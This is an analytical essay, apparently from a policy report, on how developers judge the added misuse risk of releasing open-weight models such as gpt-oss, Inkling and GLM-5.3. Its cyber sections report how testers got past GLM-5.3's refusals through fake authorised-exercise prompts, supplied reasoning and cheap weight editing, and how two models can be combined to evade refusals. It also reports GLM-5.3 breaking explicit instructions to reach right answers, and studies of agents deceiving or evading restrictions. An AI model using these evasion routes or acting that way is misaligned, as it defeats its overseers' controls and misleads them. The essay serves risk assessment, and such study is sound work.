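OpenAI rejected three of the urgent recommendations from the group as a whole. One was to count closed models' refusals as failures when comparing them with open models, which could have shown how much an open model would help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless questions, so the change would reveal little. That is reasonable, but it means these tests can't measure that extra help, which is one of the main reasons an attacker would choose an open model.

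### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. Both accept text, images and audio. The company says neither is among the most capable models, so its release decisions depended mainly on whether the models would add materially to the risk that existing open models pose. It concluded that they were unlikely to.

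Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests of the model's knowledge and practical help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The company also tested for deception and sabotage, and for everyday harms such as encouraging delusions. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the methods in more detail. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity, Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI covered general misuse, and Handshake AI covered conversations with vulnerable users.

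Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. The company describes only removing refusals, whereas OpenAI also added specialist training, so the Thinking Machines study provides less evidence about what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

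Thinking Machines has published conclusions from these tests but no scores. It does not name the open models with which it compared Inkling's dangerous capabilities, say whether it also removed those models' refusals, or explain how large a "material" increase would be. It has published only a summary of the outside testers' findings, reporting that in each area they found no meaningful new capability or, "where relevant", no meaningfully weaker safeguards than in existing open models. Readers can't tell which finding applies to which area. This matters because only the capability comparison bears on what an attacker could do after removing the refusals.

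The model card does compare Inkling's general ability with that of other named models. GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.AI, beat Inkling on all ten reasoning and agentic tests where both have scores. On a set of hard exam questions, for instance, GLM got 40.1% and Inkling got 29.7%. If dangerous ability rises with general ability, this is decent indirect evidence that Inkling added little risk.

Thinking Machines itself doubts that general capability and dangerous biological knowledge always go together. It suggests that such knowledge may depend on particular documents in the training data, so a developer could remove it without making the model less capable in general. If that is right, a weaker model could know more about pathogens than a stronger one whose developer filtered its data, and their general scores would not show the difference.

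The two companies also relied on different kinds of conclusion. OpenAI found that gpt-oss was below a fixed capability level, though outsiders can't check where that level lies, and that it added little to existing open models. Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on the comparison with existing models, pointing out that defenders already have to deal with models at or above Inkling's level. By then those models might have been dangerous, at least for cyberattacks. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided, but in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers. Although Inkling was well below Mythos Preview's level, the comparison with existing models does not by itself show that Inkling was safe.

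### Why capability is "important but not sufficient"

According to Thinking Machines, a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". A model that is no better than its rivals at anything dangerous can still make that ability available to more people. The company therefore also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use.

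A new model may increase N, the number of attempts, without changing the chance of success for someone with the best equipment. Suppose 100 people a year try an attack with an existing model that needs expensive hardware, and 4% of them succeed. A new model gives the same 4% chance but runs on an ordinary computer, so another 50 people try. That adds two successful attacks a year, even though the two models would score the same on every capability test.

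According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the compressed version of Inkling-Small needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 600 for the compressed version of Inkling. Yet Inkling-Small scored slightly higher on several tests, including advanced science questions (89.5% against 87.2%) and one set of software problems (80.2% against 77.6%). Because Inkling was already an open model when Inkling-Small came out, Thinking Machines could correctly say that the new model did not exceed what was already available, even though it roughly matched Inkling's general ability with less than a third of the memory.

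Thinking Machines argues that neither model meaningfully broadens access to dangerous capabilities, because people can already download models at least as strong in those areas. This argument holds only if the existing models are about as easy to run. That may well be true for Inkling-Small, since DeepSeek V4 Flash is about the same size and has the same score on a general index of ability. Inkling's use of audio is harder to compare because its model card gives no audio scores for any open rival. A model that can process audio and photographs might give better help to someone working in a laboratory, though it would help a student as much as an attacker.

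In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, but acknowledged that ease of fine-tuning, ease of use and rate of false answers could matter too. Gpt-oss-120b is easier to run than R1, which could raise the risk. It fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, whereas R1, with 671 billion parameters, normally needs several. Its false answers could lower the risk, because a novice who can't recognise them might get little from the model. Without web access, it gave a wrong answer 78% of the time on a test of short factual questions.

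### How rare such assessments are

Few developers do even this much. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that most evaluation methods were designed for closed models and miss the particular risks of open ones, and they propose standards suited to open models. Only one family met the four standards numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

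Gpt-oss came out during the period the review covered, and Inkling came out afterwards. The companies that released them published more about the effects of removing safeguards than most developers of open models do, so their assessments are probably better than average.

The shortage of good evaluations also affects the baseline. A developer that wants to compare its model with the most dangerous open model available needs to know what attackers could do with that model after altering it. If that model's developer never tested this, the new developer has to run the tests itself, as OpenAI would have had to with Kimi K2, or use the weaker results from the model as released.

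### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison would start by giving every model the same refusal removal, tools, number of attempts and training budget. To limit the expense, testers could run quick tests on all the rivals, then fully fine-tune only the new model and its two or three strongest competitors. If even that is too expensive, they could at least report the new model's scores before and after fine-tuning, as OpenAI did, so that readers can see how much of its lead came from fine-tuning.

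The questions should be ones that no developer could have used in training. An outside organisation could write them, keep them private and replace any that leak. There also need to be many more than the 52 on which TroubleshootingBench compared models. If two models were equally good but only one of them was right on 30% of the questions, testers would need about 740 questions to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the new model is less than five percentage points better. To rule out a three-point lead, they would need about 2,060.

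Testers would therefore have to decide in advance how large a lead would matter and show that the actual lead is smaller. Failing to find a difference would not be enough. The acceptable lead should depend on what the test measures, since a lead of a few points may matter more on a step that stops most attackers than on general biology questions.

Capability tests also need to be paired with a comparison of ease of use: what hardware each model needs, what it costs to run, and how long someone with ordinary skills would take to strip its safeguards. For biology, the most informative test would have novices do harmless laboratory tasks, some with the new model and some with the best existing one. Similar models are expected to differ only slightly, so such a trial would have to be very large to detect a difference. It may be practical only when other tests suggest a sizeable gap.

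The comparison should include every open model available when the developer decides to release its model. If a strong competing model appears late, the testers should report the results with and without it to show how much the conclusion depends on it. The developer should also name the models used for comparison and publish the scores, or give the scores to a government institute if publishing them would help attackers choose a model.

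Ideally, an independent organisation would run the final tests. A developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to test rival models thoroughly and its own half-heartedly, since both make the added risk look smaller. OpenAI tested its own model more thoroughly than its rivals', which makes its conclusion more believable, but other developers are not required to do the same.

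## Whether attackers would simply use the existing model

Even if a fair test showed that a new open model helps attackers only as much as an existing one does, releasing it would still add risk if some attackers could not, or would not, use the existing model instead. The existing-model baseline therefore depends on the assumption that an attacker who can't get one model loses nothing by turning to another.

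Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to hold. Attackers have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to be met. These are unmeasured judgements about a company that lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. The same conditions apply to an open release, but they are easier to meet in some cases than others.

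### Knowing about the other model and switching to it

Attackers may not know which model would help them most. Williams and colleagues suggest that some would choose a famous model over a more capable one they had never heard of. In the running example, an attack succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 4% with the best existing open model. Suppose 100 people try it, but only 60 know about that model. On average, 2.8 of them succeed (60 × 4% + 40 × 1%). If a well-known company then releases an equally capable model and everyone hears about it, the average rises to 4. The release adds 1.2 successful attacks on average, even though a capability test would show no difference between the models.

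By late 2026, few people with a serious interest in hacking could have missed the strongest open models, because governments and newspapers had publicised them. Versions without refusals are easy to find too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for models whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. The count doesn't measure how capable these models are or who downloads them. In biology, an attacker would have more trouble finding out which model to use, partly because developers such as Thinking Machines publish few scores for dangerous knowledge.

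Price is unlikely to stop anyone from switching. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, gives the cost of long simulated attacks on a computer network. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to run a large model privately. An attacker can rent processors or pay a company that hosts the model, but either would leave a record.

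Williams and colleagues expect the hardest switch to be from a closed model to an open one. If so, the assumption that attackers would use an existing open model is safer for the developer of a new open model than for a company that wants to relax the safeguards on a closed one. Attackers who would download the new model could probably download an old one just as easily, but someone who uses a hosted chatbot may never have set up an open model.

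Whether attackers would use the existing model also depends on who they are. Hugging Face switched to an open model during an incident, but its staff work with such models professionally. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A claim that attackers would switch to an existing model needs the same detail. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, with a seven-figure budget and good training tools, could use almost any open model, while a novice who has only used a phone app might give up.

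### Using two models together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt examined the third condition in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), which Williams and colleagues cite. They paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that refused less but could not do the difficult parts. A person or the weaker model split a harmful task into pieces that looked harmless, the capable model solved those pieces, and the weaker model used the answers to finish the task. On tasks such as writing hacking scripts, the pair succeeded far more often than either model alone.

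The models used are now well out of date, but the method doesn't depend on any particular pair. A developer therefore can't establish that a model is safe by testing it alone, since its harmless answers may supply what an attacker's other model lacks. This is less of a problem for an open model that closely duplicates an existing one, because an attacker who already has a compliant model gains little from another with the same strengths and weaknesses.

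Two models with equal scores may succeed at different tasks. Suppose an old and a new model can each break into four programs out of 100. The new model adds nothing if they are the same four. But if it breaks into a different four, an attacker with both models can break into eight, and the added risk is as large as if the old model didn't exist. Testers could check this by counting the tasks that the new model solves and no existing model does. They would have to give every model many attempts at each task, because otherwise some of the differences would be due to luck.

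### How capable the existing models were in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, existing open models had become quite good at cyberattack tasks. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

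AISI also ran longer tests, including a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these results, AISI estimated that leading open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they include no defenders. AISI also did little to elicit the open models' full ability, so it probably slightly understated what they can do.

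Safeguards on these models did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. In those tests, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete its hacking tests.

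CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a more mixed view of GLM-5.2. The model helped develop attacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, though it apparently blocked some. CAISI also thought it potentially harder to trick with prompts than the other Chinese open models it had tested. But CAISI notes that someone who runs the model privately can get around the safeguards anyway, so this matters little to an attacker who does so.

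GLM-5.2 still could not fully replace the best closed models. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that the model finished none of a set of long, multi-stage attacks. It often completed the first stages but failed to build on them to complete the rest. A skilled person might have supplied the missing steps, but a novice probably could not have.

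### GLM-5.3

The next version, GLM-5.3, came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Irregular later ran the released model through 13 attack scenarios. It completed three of them at least once and did not refuse any of them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had not recorded a better result from an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine scenarios out of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cautions that the tests were not identical.

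On 29 September, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders in April. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The gap is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of at least 4.6 points either way, so it is too small to show that either model is better at this task.

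On another 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in four, Mythos Preview in six, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese news report. GLM-5.3's lead of four to zero over GLM-5.2 is weak evidence on its own, because if the two models were equally good, one of them would still get all four successes about one time in eight.

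The safeguard results are less ambiguous. ITmedia reports that GLM-5.3 took part in harmful work in 64% of tests when Anthropic's testers pretended to be running an authorised security exercise, and in 92% when they supplied part of the model's reasoning. After they edited the weights to weaken refusals, the figure was 100%. The editing cost about $4,400 in computing. It left the model's scientific ability intact and lowered its hacking ability by only a few per cent on some tests. Fasano and colleagues say such attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on, but an outsider could not try weight editing on Claude because Anthropic does not publish its weights.

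Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones, so it gains if customers and governments distrust open weights. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that both sides of the dispute have substantial commercial interests. But other testers support the main findings. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber tasks, about four months behind the leading American systems, and Irregular found that the model refused none of the attacks it was asked to carry out. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use these capabilities too.

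When Z.ai launched the model, Baptista and Chen report, it described several layers of protection: screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to customers of a few closed-model companies. This is a reasonable argument about benefits, but of the three protections, only the training goes with the weights, and Anthropic removed that protection for $4,400. Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about Irregular's findings, according to the Straits Times.

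Test results may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would attack unfamiliar software. When Irregular asked it to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80% of the successes examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the problem affects estimates of ability more than comparisons between open and closed models.

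Other open models may also be much weaker. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, American and British government testers found in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could not run code of its choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. A developer therefore can't cite "existing open models" in general as the baseline. Until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, an attacker who wanted this ability had no comparable open model. Measured against the open models that existed then, GLM-5.3 probably added a meaningful risk, though a similar model published in October might not.

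These findings cover cyberattacks, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. The evidence for biology is weaker. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests, which suggests that it would comply if attackers used it as a substitute, but the lack of refusals doesn't show that its help would work in a laboratory.

### What a substitute does to tamper-resistant safeguards

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive attackers altering the weights. None yet withstands every kind of tampering, according to a preprint mentioned by Newsroom America. Even a safeguard that worked would not necessarily make anyone safer while an equally capable model with weak safeguards remained available.

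For a task that both models can do, the attacker will take the cheaper route. If altering the protected model costs A and using the other one costs B, the attacker pays whichever is lower:

cost to the attacker = min(A, B).

Suppose a developer's new safeguard raises A from $200 to $200,000, while B is close to zero because someone has already uploaded a version without refusals. The attacker pays almost nothing with or without the new safeguard, so it has no effect on this attack.

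That changes when the substitute is less likely to work. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack and the protected model, once altered, would give each a 10% chance of success. All of them can afford $200, but only five can afford $200,000. The rest use the substitute if there is one. For simplicity, assume nobody succeeds without AI. The table shows the average number of successful attacks.

| Cost of altering the protected model | Substitute works 10% of the time | Substitute works 2% of the time | No substitute |
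|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $200,000 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The stronger safeguard prevents no attacks if the substitute is equally good. But if the substitute works only 2% of the time, 95 people have to use the worse model and the safeguard prevents 7.6 attacks out of ten, nearly as many as it would with no substitute.

One of the five attackers who can pay $200,000 to remove the safeguard may upload the altered model. Everyone could then use it for free, and the average would go back to ten. A tamper-resistant safeguard on an open model therefore mostly delays misuse, and the length of the delay depends on whether the people who can break the safeguard want to share the result.

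An attacker may also make up for a poor substitute by trying more often. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 22 tries with the better model for a 90% chance of at least one success, and 114 with the substitute. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program can make that many attempts. In one of Anthropic's tests, a small version of GLM-5.3 built an attack from two known flaws for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, plus 20 minutes of human attention. Better protection is more useful where each failure sets the attacker back, as in an attack on a live network or an attempt to grow a pathogen. Repetition can't help if the substitute never completes the task, as with GLM-5.2 on Irregular's long attacks.

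AISI's estimate of the lag gives a rough idea of how long a safeguard might matter. If a developer released an open model as capable as the best closed ones, and its safeguards held, attackers would have no equal substitute in cybersecurity for perhaps four to seven months. If the new model only equalled GLM-5.3, attackers could use GLM-5.3 instead right away.

### Accidents and loss of control

All of this concerns people who want to do harm and will look for the best tool. Accidents increase with the number of people using risky models, so a release that duplicates an existing model can cause more accidents even if it gives attackers nothing new.

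Some substitution occurs here, because a new model takes users from older ones. Suppose a release attracts five million users and causes three serious accidents a year per million users. Three million of them switch from a model that causes two per million, and the other two million had not used AI before. The switchers account for three extra accidents a year (3 × (3 − 2)) and the new users for six (2 × 3), so the release adds nine. If the new model were as safe as the old one, it would still add four (2 × 2), all from new users. To estimate the increase, a developer needs to know where its users will come from, which no capability test can measure.

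Williams and colleagues think what they call structural risks may grow in the same way. These come from AI changing the institutions and incentives around it, for instance when many organisations hand similar decisions to similar systems.

They consider substitution least plausible for loss of control, where a second risky system could double the danger. They add that escaped systems could exchange code and strategies or reinforce one another's harmful behaviour, which could make two more than twice as dangerous as one. This is speculative, but it is the opposite of what the existing-model baseline assumes.

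GLM-5.3 shows why a developer has to assess these risks separately. In one set of Irregular's tests, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, although its instructions explicitly prohibited this. That might not matter to a criminal who wants a hacking tool, but an honest company that gives such a model access to its systems has reason to worry, and the more companies do so, the more opportunities there are for something to go wrong. The evidence so far comes from tests. The Straits Times says Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents built on Chinese models, but had found no evidence that any agent had escaped its operators' control.

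### Evidence on which models attackers choose

There is much better evidence about what attackers could do with open models than about which models they use. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) takes this observation from Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and thinks it weakens the case for banning open models.

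The lack of attributed attacks after a month does count against the most alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, discovered and traced to a particular model. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no account for its developer to inspect, and the victim may see only ordinary malicious code. The lack of attributed attacks is less reassuring because investigators usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

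At least one case suggests that attackers might not simply use an existing open model. According to CBS News, Anthropic said it had banned accounts that people had used to get help from Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. These users chose a closed model whose developer could watch them, even though open models with weaker safeguards were already available. They may not have known of an alternative, or they may have thought Claude was more useful. Some may have had legitimate purposes.

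The case is weak evidence of how common that choice is, because Anthropic can detect misuse of Claude but nobody can detect most misuse of downloaded models. Public cases will tend to involve closed models even if most attackers prefer open ones. The disclosure also doesn't cover what the banned users did next, which matters most for the baseline. They might have moved to an open model and carried on, moved and made less progress, or stopped.

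Closed-model companies could help answer this by sharing details of banned users with investigators, who might recognise the same people or methods in later incidents. Researchers could also test substitution directly by giving volunteers a harmless task that resembles part of an attack, letting them choose a model, and then blocking it. The share who find and set up another model would indicate how aware people are of alternatives and how hard it is to switch, and their results would show how much worse they did with the replacement. This would be much cheaper than a laboratory trial, although volunteers may give up sooner than a determined criminal would.

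## Whether each release lowers the bar for the next

If attackers would otherwise use an existing model, publishing a close duplicate adds little to the risk of misuse. But few new models are exact duplicates, and one that is slightly more dangerous than its rivals raises the baseline for whoever publishes next. Critics fear that each release therefore leads developers to judge the next one more leniently, and that nobody can reverse this change because nobody can recall the models.

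### Rising risk and weakening safeguards

People who warn of a ratchet often conflate two claims. The first is that society accepts more total risk with each release. The second is that developers hold each release to a lower standard of safeguards than the one before.

Weaker safeguards and a rising risk of misuse can each occur without the other. If each new open model refuses harmful requests more firmly than the last but is also a little better at hacking, the risk still rises, because an attacker who strips out the refusals gets more help with each release. If a company skips refusal training on a model that is no more dangerous than one people can already download in an uncensored version, it lowers the standard for safeguards but adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse.

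Total risk keeps rising only if some releases add to it and the additions last. Additions from open models tend to last, because the weights stay available, unless defences improve enough to cancel them out. Developers also have to judge each release only by what it adds, with nobody capping the sum. If R₀ is the risk at the start and each release may add up to d, then n releases can bring the risk to

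R₀ + n × d,

which has no upper limit as n grows.

The claim that safeguards will weaken with each release depends more on developers' motives. Developers would have to treat the existence of less protected models as a reason to leave out safeguards they would otherwise have used. Using existing models as the baseline can give them that reason. For example, filtering dangerous biology out of the training data takes work and may also remove useful knowledge. If the unfiltered model would pass the comparison with existing models, the developer doesn't need the filter to justify its release. It may still want the filter because of its customers, its reputation or the law. Safeguards will weaken from release to release only if those other reasons are too weak to maintain a minimum standard.

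### Twelve small releases and two large ones

In a hypothetical example, an attack succeeds 1% of the time with the tools already available. A rule allows developers to publish any open model that raises this rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points. Twelve developers in turn publish models that each add 0.5 points. The success rate rises to 7%, even though every release complied with the rule.

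A fixed limit of 4%, three points above the starting rate, would have stopped this halfway. The first six models bring the rate to 4%, and the seventh would bring it to 4.5%.

The same total increase could also come from two models that add three points each.

| Releases | Success rate if developers publish them all | Rule of 0.5 points per release | Fixed limit of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve that add 0.5 points each | 7% | All twelve pass | Six pass, the seventh fails |
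| Two that add 3 points each | 7% | Both fail | The first passes, the second fails |

The rule for single releases blocks the two large models, which keeps the rate at 1%, but it allows the twelve small ones, which together raise the rate to 7%. Small steps give defenders time to adapt and governments a chance to intervene if attacks increase, but this helps little unless somebody tracks the cumulative increase in the rate and can stop the next release.

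The rule can also pass a model that it previously failed. Suppose a company has a model that would raise the success rate from 1% to 4%. It fails because it adds three percentage points. The company waits while its competitors publish five smaller improvements, which bring the rate to 3.5%. The same model now adds only half a point, so it passes, although the company has done nothing to make it safer.

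The RAND review of developers' evaluations covered 37 families of open-weight models released over 16 months. At that rate, twelve releases would take about five months. For misuse, however, the releases that matter are those that beat everything already available at some dangerous task, and there were probably far fewer of these.

The example also leaves out improvements in defence. If defenders cut the success rate by 0.3 points between releases, the rate after the twelfth release is 3.7%, and the fixed limit would not have stopped any of the twelve. Whether risk keeps rising therefore depends on how quickly defences improve compared with open models. In cybersecurity, a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it. In biology, if Amodei is right that defences take years, the increases from each release would add up almost in full.

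### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep" when several models each add too little risk to cross a developer's threshold for "net new" danger, but the small increases compound into a large one.

Whether the increases in risk from successive releases compound or add up depends on how developers set the limit. If a rule lets each release raise the existing risk by a tenth, instead of by a fixed number of percentage points, a 1% risk could grow to 3.1% after twelve releases and 9.8% after twenty-four. The first release could add 0.1 percentage points and the twenty-fourth could add 0.9, because the permitted increase grows with the risk. Developers who promise not to increase risk "substantially" or "materially" don't usually say whether they mean percentage points or proportions.

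Even under a rule that forbids any increase in risk, risk can rise over several releases if each model is compared only with the latest one, because tests miss small increases. Suppose attackers succeed 4% of the time with the best existing open model and 6% of the time with a new one. An experimenter who makes 500 attempts with each model would miss this difference about 70% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. If the developer then publishes the model, the next developer's baseline becomes 6%, and a third model that raises the rate to 8% would probably pass as well. Comparing the third model with the original one, using the same number of attempts, would reveal the increase from 4% to 8% about three times in four.

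OpenAI recognised this problem when it published gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* advises developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, in case a series of open releases raises capabilities to the High or Critical level in small steps. OpenAI also explains there that it put more emphasis on the comparison with existing technology than it had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little to limit the harm once the weights are public, so it matters more what the release would change. That is sensible for a single decision, but because releases are permanent, small increases can accumulate over many decisions.

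### Two ways for standards to decline

Williams and colleagues describe two ways that comparing risk with competitors could erode safety standards. Both begin with companies lowering their safeguards, whereas risk creep can happen when safeguards stay the same and models become more capable.

In the gradual version, called the "boiling frog", several companies each weaken their safeguards a little, and each may reasonably conclude that its own contribution to the total risk is small. The combined increase could still be substantial, and it might go unnoticed if no regulator is tracking the total.

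In a sudden decline in safety standards, or "race to the bottom", one company abandons a safety norm and others quickly lower their own safeguards to stay competitive, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. Williams and colleagues think intense competition makes this possible unless a government or regulator can intervene. They expect a gradual decline to provoke less immediate public anger, though researchers or journalists might still notice it, especially after a visible incident.

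A single careless release can immediately change which open-weight models the comparison permits. In the invented example, suppose the success rate is still 1% and a careful company holds back a model that would raise it to 3%. A careless rival then publishes an untested model that raises the rate to 4%. If attackers will use whichever model is best, the careful company can now publish its own model without raising the rate further. It could also drop any planned filtering of its next model's training data, provided the unfiltered model would not raise the rate above 4.5%.

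This makes the rule fragile. It binds only the developers who choose to follow it, and its strictness depends on what other developers release.

Even a responsible company could start the decline. Williams and colleagues note that under its 2025 framework, Meta weighed benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below the critical threshold. Meta might therefore have accepted weaker safeguards on a model it expected to be especially useful. Another company could then cite that model to justify weakening its own safeguards, even if its own product lacked those benefits.

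The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies take existing open models into account when deciding how well to protect their own models from theft. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may do the same for measures that prevent misuse or accidents.

### The record since Llama 2

If the existing-model baseline has already lowered standards, there should be signs of it in what developers published with their models. The table below covers some of the main open releases between July 2023 and November 2026. Its sources are mostly the developers' own papers and announcements, including Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, its model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B* and its announcement *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The entry for Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, relies on a Russian news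 report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

| Release | What the developer compared it with | Safeguards in the model | Existing open models cited as a reason for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Other open and closed chatbots, for unsafe answers | Refusal training in the chat version but not the base version | None known |
| Llama 3, July 2024 | Web search, for help with weapons and hacking | Refusal training | None known |
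| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Three open models, the closed model o3 and OpenAI's High level | Filtered biology data, refusal training | Yes, as one of the reasons |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba models, soon after gpt-oss | No evaluation comparable to OpenAI's | Unclear | None known |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Existing open models | Refusal training, some filtering of data for safety | Yes, as the main reason |
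| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Meta's own framework | Refusal training, confirmation before irreversible actions | None known |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | None known | Training to reject malicious tasks | None known |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Meta's own framework | Additional safety training for the open version | None in the announcement |
| Mistral Large 4, by November 2026 | Other open models, for refusal rates | Refusal training | None known |

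The entry for DeepSeek and Alibaba comes from *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations. They write that within weeks of gpt-oss the two companies published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. They also call OpenAI's comparison a "moving target". That is a fair description of the comparison with other open models, but OpenAI also tested gpt-oss against its High level, which did not change when rivals released new models.

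In this record, only OpenAI and Thinking Machines clearly cited existing open models as a reason to release their own. That is weak evidence that each release lowers the bar for the next. But developers who published little about their decisions may have reasoned the same way in private. DeepSeek or Alibaba might have looked at gpt-oss and concluded that they had nothing to test, or they might equally have released their models without considering the matter.

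Safeguards have not steadily declined from one release to the next. Llama 2 set a low starting point, because anyone could download the base version, which had no refusal training to remove. Most developers of the later models in the table trained them to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI also filtered its training data. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public.

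Mistral treats strong refusals as a selling point. It says Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three tests, the highest rate of any open model by its own figures. A developer that competes on refusal rates is not obviously taking advantage of its rivals' weaknesses. But Mistral warns customers that the protections on its hosted service do not come with the downloaded model, so they have to supply their own.

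Developers' disclosures have not improved as clearly. OpenAI published detailed scores for gpt-oss in 2025, while Thinking Machines published only conclusions about Inkling's dangerous capabilities. Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds in its framework, referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Anyone could already download the weights when Meta made that promise, so any flaw outsiders found in the full report would come too late to affect the decision to release them.

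The other claim, that accepted risk is rising, has more support. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it might add a small amount of new biological capability, and risk creep is made up of such steps. In cybersecurity, the tests by Anthropic and CAISI suggest that GLM-5.3 is more capable than every earlier open model.

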